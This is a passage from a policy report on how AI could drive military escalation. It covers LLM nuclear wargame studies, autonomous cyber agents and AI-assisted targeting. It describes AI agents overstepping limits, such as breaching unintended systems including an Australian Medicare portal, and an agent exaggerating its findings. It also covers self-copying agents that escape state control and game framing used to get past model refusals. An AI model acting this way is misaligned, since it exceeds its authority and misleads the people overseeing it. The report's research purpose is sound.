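He anticipates the criticism that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He replies that each model played both states, and that the three behaved very differently when given the same briefings. This is a good defence of the differences between the models, but it does less to explain the high overall level of escalation, because every game used the same rules and the same two leaders. The profile of Beta's leader, for instance, described him as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, and some of Gemini's most quoted remarks about using unpredictability as a tool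 come from games in which it played him.

### Experiments that found restraint

Six months earlier, the same researcher had reached nearly the opposite result. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether language models, like people, take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. He gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 a crisis at sea, a border dispute and a quarrel over a trade route. Each crisis offered three choices:

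- Negotiating secured half a point of advantage for certain.
- Matching the rival's move gave a 50 per cent chance of one point.
- Escalating gave a 25 per cent chance of two points.

All three options are worth an average of half a point (1 × 0.5, 0.5 × 1 and 0.25 × 2). The models escalated once in more than 700 valid decisions in English. Payne concluded that earlier warnings about escalation by language models were "overly simplistic".

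The finding of a single case depends partly on how the options were labelled. Matching a rival's move could mean sending forces into contested waters, which the other side might well regard as a significant escalation. When the wording stressed losses, the models chose to match about 75 per cent of the time in both the maritime and border crises. When it stressed gains, they did so 45 per cent of the time at sea and 32 per cent on the border. The models therefore became more confrontational when the wording stressed losses, but they stopped at the middle option.

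The two studies also set different incentives. In the crisis study, escalating offered no better return than negotiating and carried more risk, whereas in the nuclear tournament the more severe action won territory. Claude Sonnet 4, which took part in both, threatened cities in most of its tournament games but chose the top option at most once in the English-language crises.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the alarming results. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war for several turns. League and Dawson had expected escalation because of the earlier studies, and were surprised enough to raise the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They argue that nobody yet knows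 what causes AI escalation.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes by far the largest test, which has no opponents and no winner. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named state. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and the wording and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 responses.

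The share of escalation responses that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations of actual nuclear use made up under 2 per cent of each model's responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

The models' choices depended more on which state they were advising than on the wording. They chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be sensible, because states have different doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake, and raising a large nuclear strike as a possible response, increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. These sentences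 had no statistically significant effect on the other five models.

### Why the results differ so much

The models differ, but the same model can also look reckless in one experiment and restrained in another, as a third study of GPT-5.2 shows. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against a state without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch would win the game immediately, and the other state could not retaliate. The instructions told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

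| Experiment | GPT-5.2's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne's tournament | Leads a nuclear power against another one for up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical level on 64% of the sides it played, but never deliberately chose strategic war |
| Touchent | Advises on a single move in which launching guarantees victory | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommends a step to a real state, with nothing to win | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses |

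The table shows that the models' answers depend strongly on the opponent and the reward. A model that launches when told that launching wins a game without penalty has answered correctly in a narrow sense. Touchent made the test deliberately amoral to see which models would hold back anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English-language runs when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90 per cent of runs when it would otherwise lose.

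Presenting the decision as a game also removes a safeguard. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, but all nine took part once the question became a move in an academic game. In 2025, Payne left out a newer Gemini model because it often declined to make decisions in military scenarios. These experiments therefore tend to measure how models behave after a researcher has found wording that gets past refusals or has excluded the more reluctant models. An official who was refused advice after asking directly might get plenty by calling the problem a simulation.

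The language a model works in can also change how often it escalates, even when the facts of the crisis stay the same. In an evenly balanced game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which the model had to write out its reasoning. Launches fell from 93 per cent with English reasoning to 37 per cent with Japanese. The same model was more restrained in French when its side was already winning. Yet in Payne's 2025 study, a French version of the border dispute produced 12 choices to escalate, compared with one across all the English scenarios.

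Users can deliberately reduce how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried two simple changes: lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, and adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
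|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model must first write about balancing its aims against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model must first write about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear attacks disappeared when the model had to write about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence shows that careless use accounts for some of the escalation in earlier studies, but it comes from one small model and ten runs of each version, and scores still rose over the 14 days. They also did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their goals, so some of the calmer advice may have been bad. If 50 words can make a model more cautious, an impatient official could presumably use as few to make it less cautious. Lowering the temperature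 makes answers more predictable, which helps only if the model's most likely answer is good.

### Comparisons with people

Most of these experiments cannot show whether a model that recommends force in a fifth of cases is more or less cautious than a human staff, because no people faced the same scenarios. The exception is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Lamparth, Corso and colleagues divided 107 national security experts into 21 teams. The teams advised an American president during a standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and again after a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and killed Chinese sailors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams of six players in the same crisis, which offered 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

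GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose eight about as often. In the first part of the crisis, GPT-3.5 chose more often than the experts to let the new weapon fire automatically, and GPT-4 chose more often to let it select targets. But both models also chose more often to hold fire unless the Chinese fired first. Lamparth and colleagues judged the models more likely than the experts to escalate in this part of the crisis and found no clear pattern in the second part.

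The simulated discussions were stranger than the decisions. The players hardly argued, and the researchers describe a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that all the players were pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the outcome. Real advisers disagree, and one adviser's objection can stop a bad plan. A leader who asked one of these models to simulate a staff debate would have seen apparent agreement on a plan that no one had tested. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old, though, and newer models may argue more convincingly.

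Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that calling games between models wargames is a category error. They write that wargames exist to study how people judge and argue under pressure, while a game between models provides data only about models. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's likely response, and sort the notes afterwards.

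They also find the escalation unsurprising. The published literature on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, but contains much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and officials' private doubts rarely reach models' training data.

Their criticism is persuasive against using the tournament to predict how human leaders would behave. It is less persuasive when the tournament is used to study the advice models give, because a leader taking that advice needs to know the model's own tendencies. If the training texts are skewed, the advice may be too, but the skew cannot fully explain the tournament's results, since models trained on much the same literature almost never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues.

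Payne had already conceded part of this criticism in his paper, published two months earlier. He writes that AI simulation can help strategists "only if properly calibrated" against what they know of human reasoning. Panda and Reddie also misstate one of his ideas. They say he suggests that training with human feedback makes models escalate, but he hypothesises that it restrained GPT-5.2 until a deadline overcame the restraint. His hypothesis fits the behaviour of GPT-4-Base better, since that model had no such training and escalated most in 2024.

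A more realistic design might narrow the gap between models and people. Leo Keay describes one in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. His scenarios include an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030 and a conflict among the United States, China and Russia in 2035. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and has it weigh escalation against restraint before deciding.

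Over hundreds of runs, nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose the regional war, well before its national survival was in doubt. It usually stayed limited, and the runs most often ended in stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. Keay reports that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions, but he had built insights from such exercises into the simulations, which weakens the agreement as evidence. He presents the results as a way to explore possible paths, not as a forecast.

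### Advice in a real crisis

None of these experiments gave a model's advice to a real leader, so the tournament's 95 per cent does not estimate the chance that AI advice would lead to nuclear war. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he adds that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions. To measure the effect of advice, researchers would have to give officials the same crisis with and without a model and compare their decisions. Some officials might follow a poor recommendation because of automation bias, while others might dismiss a good one because a machine wrote it.

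The benchmark suggests that advice to threaten is a more realistic danger than advice to launch. Few leaders would start a nuclear war because a chatbot suggested it. They would more readily accept advice to make a threat, especially if it is listed between a conventional strike and a nuclear one, where it can look moderate. The rival might respond to the threat by dispersing its missiles or raising its alert level.

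The best-supported problem is that models answer the same question inconsistently. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who asks only once cannot tell that the next answer might have been different.

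An aide who already favours force could also keep asking a model until it recommends force, then leave the other answers out of the briefing. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, the chance of getting that recommendation at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Showing the leader every answer, along with the wording of the question, would make this harder.

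Fixed menus also prevent models from proposing unlisted options, as a real adviser could. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the options in a sample of escalation questions, the models did so in 12 of 64 responses. Their alternatives mostly combined or qualified the listed options, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure. Staff who ask open questions may therefore get more nuanced advice than the experiments record, although that advice will be harder to score.

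The findings apply to specific model versions, which developers replace within months. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its answers. To learn how its system would behave in a crisis, an armed force would have to test it in the form its staff use, many times and with several wordings, and again after each update.

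## Cyber operations by AI agents

An AI agent that breaks into computers can do harm directly, whereas bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it. The agent needs a route to its target, usually a network connection, but it can use a security flaw or a stolen password to gain access that nobody granted it. Governments have hacked one another for decades without starting a war, so the danger depends on what changes when software chooses each step and people check its work later.

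### Spying or preparing to attack

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, distinguishes espionage, which collects data from a computer system without otherwise damaging it, from an attack, which undermines the system, typically by corrupting its data or making them unavailable. The effects are very different, but a defender who has just found an intruder often cannot tell whether to expect espionage or an attack.

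Most serious cyberattacks need long preparation inside the target's network. As Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) explain in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, attackers have to learn how the network works, find its weak points and secure a way back in. Iranian hackers spent months inside the networks of the oil company Saudi Aramco before they attacked in 2012. Spies do many of the same things to read files, and they can switch to sabotage without leaving any sign. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 had first broken in to spy.

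Defenders have some clues about whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. A power station's control system holds few secrets, so an intruder there is more likely to be preparing an attack. A sudden rise in traffic between the intruder and its hidden code may mean that an attack is near, but it may also be routine spying. The intruding government cannot easily reassure its victim, because it would probably lose its access if it admitted the operation, and the victim might not believe the explanation.

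Defenders search their networks harder during a crisis, so they may discover code that has been there for years in the middle of a standoff. Buchanan and Cunningham describe four ways a government might respond:

- It judges the threat serious and uses force to pre-empt or punish an attack.
- It uses force because the intrusion adds to other reasons it already had for fighting.
- It decides that the threatened attack is bluster and does not use force.
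- It takes the threat seriously but holds back for political or strategic reasons.

Buchanan and Cunningham call the first response inadvertent escalation and the second deliberate. To see which was likely between the United States and China, they studied both countries' official statements, procedures and military organisations. American policy acknowledged that a rival might mistake spying for preparation. Chinese writers recognised that preparation and attack are hard to tell apart, but did not discuss how this could escalate a crisis. The two countries also had no crisis hotline specifically for cyber incidents. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that nobody can dismiss the risk, though they concede that their evidence could support the opposite view. The two countries had not had a military crisis since they developed cyber weapons in the mid-2000s, so there was no direct test.

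### Working out who did it

The victim also has to identify the intruder, a task called attribution. Investigators compare the code with earlier cases, trace the computers the attack passed through and look for a group's habits, such as its language and working hours. Attackers try to avoid identification by working through other people's machines or using criminal groups as proxies. Autonomous agents could make attribution harder, since software can run at any hour and write in any language.

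During a crisis, leaders will probably suspect the rival they already fear. They may well be right, but a third party could exploit this suspicion, as in Johnson's example of a hacker who poses as someone else.

Slow attribution can also help limit escalation. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, argue that the time needed to identify an attacker allows tempers to cool and leaders to consider other options. This works if leaders believe it is safe to wait, which is less likely when the intruder is in a system that controls nuclear weapons.

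### How a network's shape affects nuclear risk

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution argues that the danger depends partly on how the victim has built its network. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), she describes a network as a set of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, joined by links. A node with many links is a hub. She asks whether information flows through a few large hubs or many small nodes, and whether nuclear and conventional forces share parts of the network, a problem called entanglement.

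| | A few large hubs, few paths between them | Many small nodes, many paths between them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional forces share parts | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate networks | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Running a network through a few hubs makes it efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. An attacker confident of blinding its rival's nuclear forces this way may be tempted to strike first. Keeping different forces on separate networks increases that confidence, because the attacker knows which forces it is hitting. The rival may also have a reason to strike first. Schneider thinks a small nuclear power such as North Korea would need little prompting to use its weapons if it feared losing control of them.

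A hub that conventional and nuclear forces share is a tempting target even in a limited conventional war. Losing it would also weaken the defender's nuclear warning, which creates the danger of inadvertent escalation Posen described. With many small shared nodes, a single attack does less damage, but the network is so complicated that neither side can predict all the effects of a fault, which makes accidents more likely.

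Real nuclear forces combine these designs. The sensors that watch for missile launches are now numerous and varied, so hacking one achieves little, but they send their data to a few processing centres. There are fewer delivery platforms than there were during the Cold War. An attacker trying to disable the weapons themselves would probably have to tamper with components in their supply chains, which takes years. Command posts are scarce because leaders want tight control over launch orders. Schneider considers them the hardest targets to reach and the most dangerous to lose.

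She is most worried about attacks that undermine trust in data. If hackers cut the power to a processing centre, its staff notice and start a generator, but if the hackers alter the data instead, the centre keeps running and officers may act on a false picture. Once the officers find one false reading, they cannot tell which of the others to believe, so a small manipulation could destroy confidence in the whole system. Software that combines data from many sensors can make this worse, because operators who do not understand how it reaches a result cannot easily check that result.

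The danger would be greatest if fear of hacking had already led a government to put its weapons on alert or to let local commanders decide when to fire. A crew with only minutes to decide might then treat an unexplained error as the start of an attack.

Schneider derives these claims from network theory and has not tested them against a record of attacks on nuclear forces. They also do not fit her own table perfectly, because the table links accidents to networks of many small nodes, while her worst case for an accident is false data at a large hub. Modern warning networks have both many small nodes and large hubs, so a real network may not fit in a single cell of the table. She adds that people have so far been very cautious about false alarms in nuclear warning, especially when hacking was the cause, and she does not expect cyber operations to have "Armageddon effects".

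### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

Erica Lonergan is the best-known defender of the view that cyber operations seldom lead to war. In their 2019 article, where her name appears as Borghard, she and Shawn Lonergan ask why hacking has not already caused serious escalation if it is so dangerous. They cite a survey of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, which found that governments usually answered minor intrusions with similarly minor ones. A study for the Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion with data up to 2016.

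Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases in which a state used physical force in response to hacking. One was an American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015, and the other was an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither response widened the conflict, though both were against groups with little ability to escalate. Russia's NotPetya malware of 2017, the costliest cyberattack on record at the time, did an estimated $10 billion of damage, but no government treated it as an act of war.

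They give four reasons for this restraint:

- **Availability.** A government that wants to retaliate may have no access to a suitable target. Access takes a long time to gain and can vanish when the victim updates its software. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that American cyber capabilities "rarely last 6 months".
- **Limited damage.** No one had reportedly died as a direct result of a cyberattack in more than 30 years of recorded operations. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut power to 225,000 customers for several hours. By comparison, Hurricane Sandy left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, and the long outages led to about 50 deaths.
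- **Trade-offs.** Using a cyber weapon usually reveals it, so it may not work again. An attack can also cost a government a valuable source of intelligence.
- **Disproportion.** Lost data and money do not provoke the public as bombs do, so leaders feel less pressure to reply with missiles.

Later work strengthened the historical case. The Lonergans' *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023) examines American rivalries with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and finds little support for the idea that espionage campaigns cause escalation. In a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, Erica Lonergan notes that wargames, surveys, statistical studies and case studies have all supported the same conclusion. She also sees emerging evidence that cyber operations could help calm a crisis.

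In the 2019 article, the Lonergans accept that escalation becomes more likely when the stakes are high. Some leaders may prefer to use their access before they lose it, and two governments may disagree about how much harm an attack did. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) makes the related argument that cyber conflict can hasten war in an acute crisis. If leaders think war is coming, they may want to use cyber weapons early, while surprise still gives them an advantage.

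The reassuring evidence conflicts with Schneider less than it first appears to. It comes mostly from peacetime and from conflicts with limited stakes. It gives good reason to doubt that an ordinary hack will start a war, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk from an intruder in a nuclear system during a standoff between great powers, because the data contain hardly any such cases.

### What autonomy adds

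Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* summarises a 2026 study of what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. These would carry out entire campaigns that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The article largely accepts that states have strong reasons to avoid deliberate escalation. It gives more weight to the risk that agents will make inadvertent escalation more likely, by allowing more frequent attacks on military systems with tools that fail in less familiar ways.

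Scale matters because a shortage of skilled people has limited cyber operations. Russian hacking became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, as the hackers used up the technical resources they had prepared. Agents could ease that shortage, which would weaken the first of the Lonergans' four reasons. More operations also create more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of straying into a system that nuclear forces use. A state that ran 20 independent operations a year would have about a 2 per cent chance of at least one such error. If it ran 2,000, the chance would be about 86 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰).

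Faster operations would shorten the pauses in which the Lonergans expect tempers to cool. An agent that loses access to a network might find another way in before officials have met to discuss the first intrusion. The victim might in turn rely on automated defences.

Cyber weapons have gone beyond their intended targets. NotPetya, which had no ability to reason, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. An AI agent can also go beyond its intended targets by deciding that a system nobody mentioned would help it complete its task. It might follow its instructions exactly and still do something its operators would have forbidden.

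The operators may then be unable to explain what happened. They can log every command the agent ran, but the log may not show why the agent chose those commands, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong. A government could honestly deny ordering an attack but be unable to show its rival what its software was trying to do.

Autonomy could make some operations safer. An agent can check every machine it enters against a list of forbidden systems without getting tired or bored. But its operators have to know what belongs on the list, and states try hard to hide which computers their nuclear forces depend on.

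### Agents that outlive their orders

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a state could lose control of such an agent altogether. Software can copy itself to other computers, so seizing one machine might not stop the agent, whereas a rogue drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. Copies in many countries would be even harder to remove.

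They expect governments to build these agents anyway and to deploy them before testing is complete. Threats against electricity, fuel and water supplies could give a state leverage over its enemies. A small state might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders or cut them off.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too brittle to work without supervision. They reply that network traffic is more orderly than a battlefield, and that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without being able to adapt. This shows that crude software can do great harm, but not that an agent could survive for months while defenders hunted it. Even an unreliable agent may do enough harm to escalate a conflict.

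Dubber and Lazar also address the objection that a large model would be too conspicuous to hide, pointing out that attackers have taken hundreds of gigabytes from major organisations without being detected quickly. The copied model would then have to keep running. They acknowledge that splitting it across distant computers would slow it down, but they regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

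The last objection is that governments could agree to ban these agents. Dubber and Lazar doubt a ban would work, because inspectors would have trouble verifying it and a state that revealed its cyber weapons would make them useless.

A surviving copy of an agent could cause particular trouble after a ceasefire. If it kept attacking, the victim would have to decide whether the other government had lost control of its software or deliberately broken the agreement.

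### An agent in the wrong system

Two hypothetical nuclear-armed states, Arvia and Belmar, are in a standoff over an island. Arvia's cyber command sends an AI agent into Belmar's military logistics network to map it, with orders not to damage anything.

| Day | What happens | What Arvia knows | What Belmar knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent enters the logistics network. | It has ordered a mapping mission. | Nothing. |
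| 2 | The agent copies itself to a server that schedules repairs for both supply lorries and nuclear missile launchers. | A progress report lists another logistics server. | Nothing. |
| 3 | Belmar's defenders find the agent on that server. | One copy has stopped reporting. Operators assume that Belmar caught it spying on supplies. | Unknown code is in a system that its nuclear forces use. It does not know who sent the code, what it is for or where else it may be. |
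| 4 | Belmar moves its launchers out of their bases. | Satellites show nuclear launchers on the move, for no reason that Arvia can see. | It is protecting its launchers from a possible attack. |
| 5 | Belmar accuses Arvia of attacking its nuclear forces, and Arvia denies it. | It ordered no such attack. Its records show that the agent entered the server, but not why. | The denial does not fit the code that its investigators have found. |

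The agent's entry into the shared server is accidental escalation, and Belmar's decision to move its launchers is inadvertent escalation. By the fifth day, each government has evidence that the other is preparing for nuclear war, although neither has decided to start one.

Schneider's worry about trust applies here even though the agent changed no repair schedules, because Belmar cannot be sure of that. It has to check whether its launchers are fit for use, and it may wonder whether an intruder has altered anything else.

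Arvia could admit the mistake, but that would reveal a secret operation, and Belmar might doubt the explanation because a government that had planned a first strike might say the same thing. A communication channel that both sides trusted before the crisis would help. In 2013, for example, the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres to exchange messages about cyber incidents.

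Human hackers might have followed the same route into the server, but a person who noticed missile launchers in the schedule could have stopped and called a superior. Arvia could instruct its agent to do the same, though the agent would still have to recognise what it had found. Belmar could reduce the risk by giving its nuclear forces a separate repair system.

### What has already happened

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it judged to be members of a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations around the world. According to Just Security, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, making it the first known large campaign that an AI system mostly planned and executed. Anthropic reported that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings.

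The campaign was espionage and did not lead to a military crisis, which fits the Lonergans' account. Anthropic could investigate it because the hackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have had records of the activity, and attribution would have been harder. The agent also exaggerated its findings, and a government that relied on such an account might give a rival false information in good faith.

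Other public evidence about China and Russia mostly concerns AI that assists human hackers. Dubber and Lazar cite reports that units from both countries have used language models to translate documents, sort through stolen email and map networks. In 2025 they found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent. Secret programmes may be further along, so the public evidence does not establish which country is ahead.

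An agent can also enter a foreign government's system without orders from any state. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the technology publication Information Age. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

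Australia is an American ally and the portal had no military role, so there was little danger of escalation. A similar breach of a rival's defence ministry during a crisis would be more serious. The rival's leaders might not believe that a private company's agent had acted without government orders, and the company's own government might not yet know about the breach. A three-month delay would be too long if those leaders had only hours to decide how to respond.

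### American military programmes

Just Security reports that the US cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defence and disruption. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, has since taken steps towards using it for both.

Its most controversial project is ECHOTRIBBLE, which would use AI agents to find and "neutralize" targets in computer networks. Stanciuc found public records in which the organisers require the tool to "operate with minimal human oversight" (*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, 2026). They also want it to work in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In an example from their slides, the tool starts on a laptop and produces versions of itself for a tablet and two desktop computers nearby.

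For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained further documents that the Army had circulated to possible contractors, in which it describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it from the machine. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous". He pointed out that AI systems have already attacked unintended targets.

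The Army is still at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and officials chose one on 8 October 2026 but have not yet awarded a contract. Slides from June listed a prototype date of around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. If the winning company needs six months from the contract, it will not finish the prototype until 2027.

US Army Cyber Command already uses 17 groups of AI agents to search the American military's own network for intruders every day. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force*, the command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for different cyber jobs. The task force has about ten members. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that "right now, today, humans are all responsible for risk" and that the Army had not let any agents accept risk on their own behalf. AFCEA,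 a defence and communications association, reported that he told an audience the command trains each agent for a particular job, "so there's no rogue things going on here".

Eubank's assurance is less clear for an agent sent into a foreign network. A commander may accept responsibility for a mission before it starts but have no say in the choices the agent makes during it. In the imagined crisis, an officer in Arvia accepted the risk of mapping a logistics network, but nobody considered the risk of entering a system shared with nuclear forces.

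DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes Project Griffin, an Army pilot programme for agents that would respond to intrusions automatically. The Army has asked for stricter controls on these agents: a full record of their actions, a switch that can stop pending actions within seconds and a way to undo commands. One official called OpenAI's unintended attack on the AI company Hugging Face a "reality check". These controls could limit the damage from a mistake on the Army's own network, but undoing a command on a rival's network would not remove the suspicion it had caused.

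Officials also expect agents to gain more freedom. In April 2026, the Army and a group of technology companies rehearsed a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to attack American military networks faster than people could defend them. Eubank said afterwards that AI was "not just about augmenting the human" (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). Another participant in the discussion told reporters that the Army might have "a different risk appetite" in a conflict than in peacetime, according to Breaking Defense. If so, commanders would be most willing to loosen their control over agents during a conflict, when a stray intrusion would be most dangerous.

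## Autonomous weapons and shrinking time to decide

Leaders usually need time to hold back in a crisis, and AI can reduce that time in two ways. It can speed up the work that leads to a strike, so that people approve more attacks and spend less time on each. Automated systems on opposing sides can also react to each other before anyone steps in, which analysts often call a flash war. The war with Iran provides evidence about rapid human approval. Nobody has documented a flash war, so concern about one rests on theory, comparisons and a few accidents.

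### Targeting in the war with Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It did so through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and planning platform. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, described the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

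Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone footage for militants. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications in a single picture of the battlefield. When a user picks a target, Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike it and suggests weapons and a line of attack. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. With Claude added, commanders could also rank targets by importance and get a new list within minutes of a damage report.

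Cooper said that humans would always make the final decision to fire, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Congress has had trouble checking this. When a reporter asked whether a person always approves strikes, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. His answer doesn't show that any strike went ahead without approval. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses later told Congress that approval alone may not give people control over AI-enabled decisions.

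The daily totals come from the published accounts, but the staffing figures here are invented. Suppose 20 officers each spend 12 hours a day reviewing targets. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day.

| Pace | Targets per day | Minutes each, with one reviewer per target | Minutes each, with two reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 42 | 21 |
| First day in Iran | 1,000 | 14 | 7 |
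| Highest pace claimed for Maven | 5,000 | 3 | 1.4 |

The highest figure comes from a book on Project Maven that Kane and Chaudhry cite. The average is close to a CSIS estimate, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

Fourteen minutes may be enough to review an isolated radar that analysts have watched for years, but it is probably too short to find out whether a building has changed hands, which could mean calling another agency and waiting for an answer. Planners prepare many opening targets before a war starts, so officers may have had weeks to review some of the first thousand. But long preparation does not guarantee a careful check. American forces hit the school in Minab on that first day because of outdated data.

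Having very little time to decide was dangerous before AI. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said that the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). They could use the time saved to check targets or to strike more of them. The pace of strikes in Iran suggests that American commanders used at least some of it to strike more.

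The risk of escalation depends on the enemy. The White House said strikes on Iran hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these strikes could not threaten a nuclear arsenal. In a war with China or Russia, the same categories of target would include the radars and command posts that Posen worried about. A reviewer with 14 minutes would have to know whether a command post also passes on nuclear orders, which the enemy would have tried to hide.

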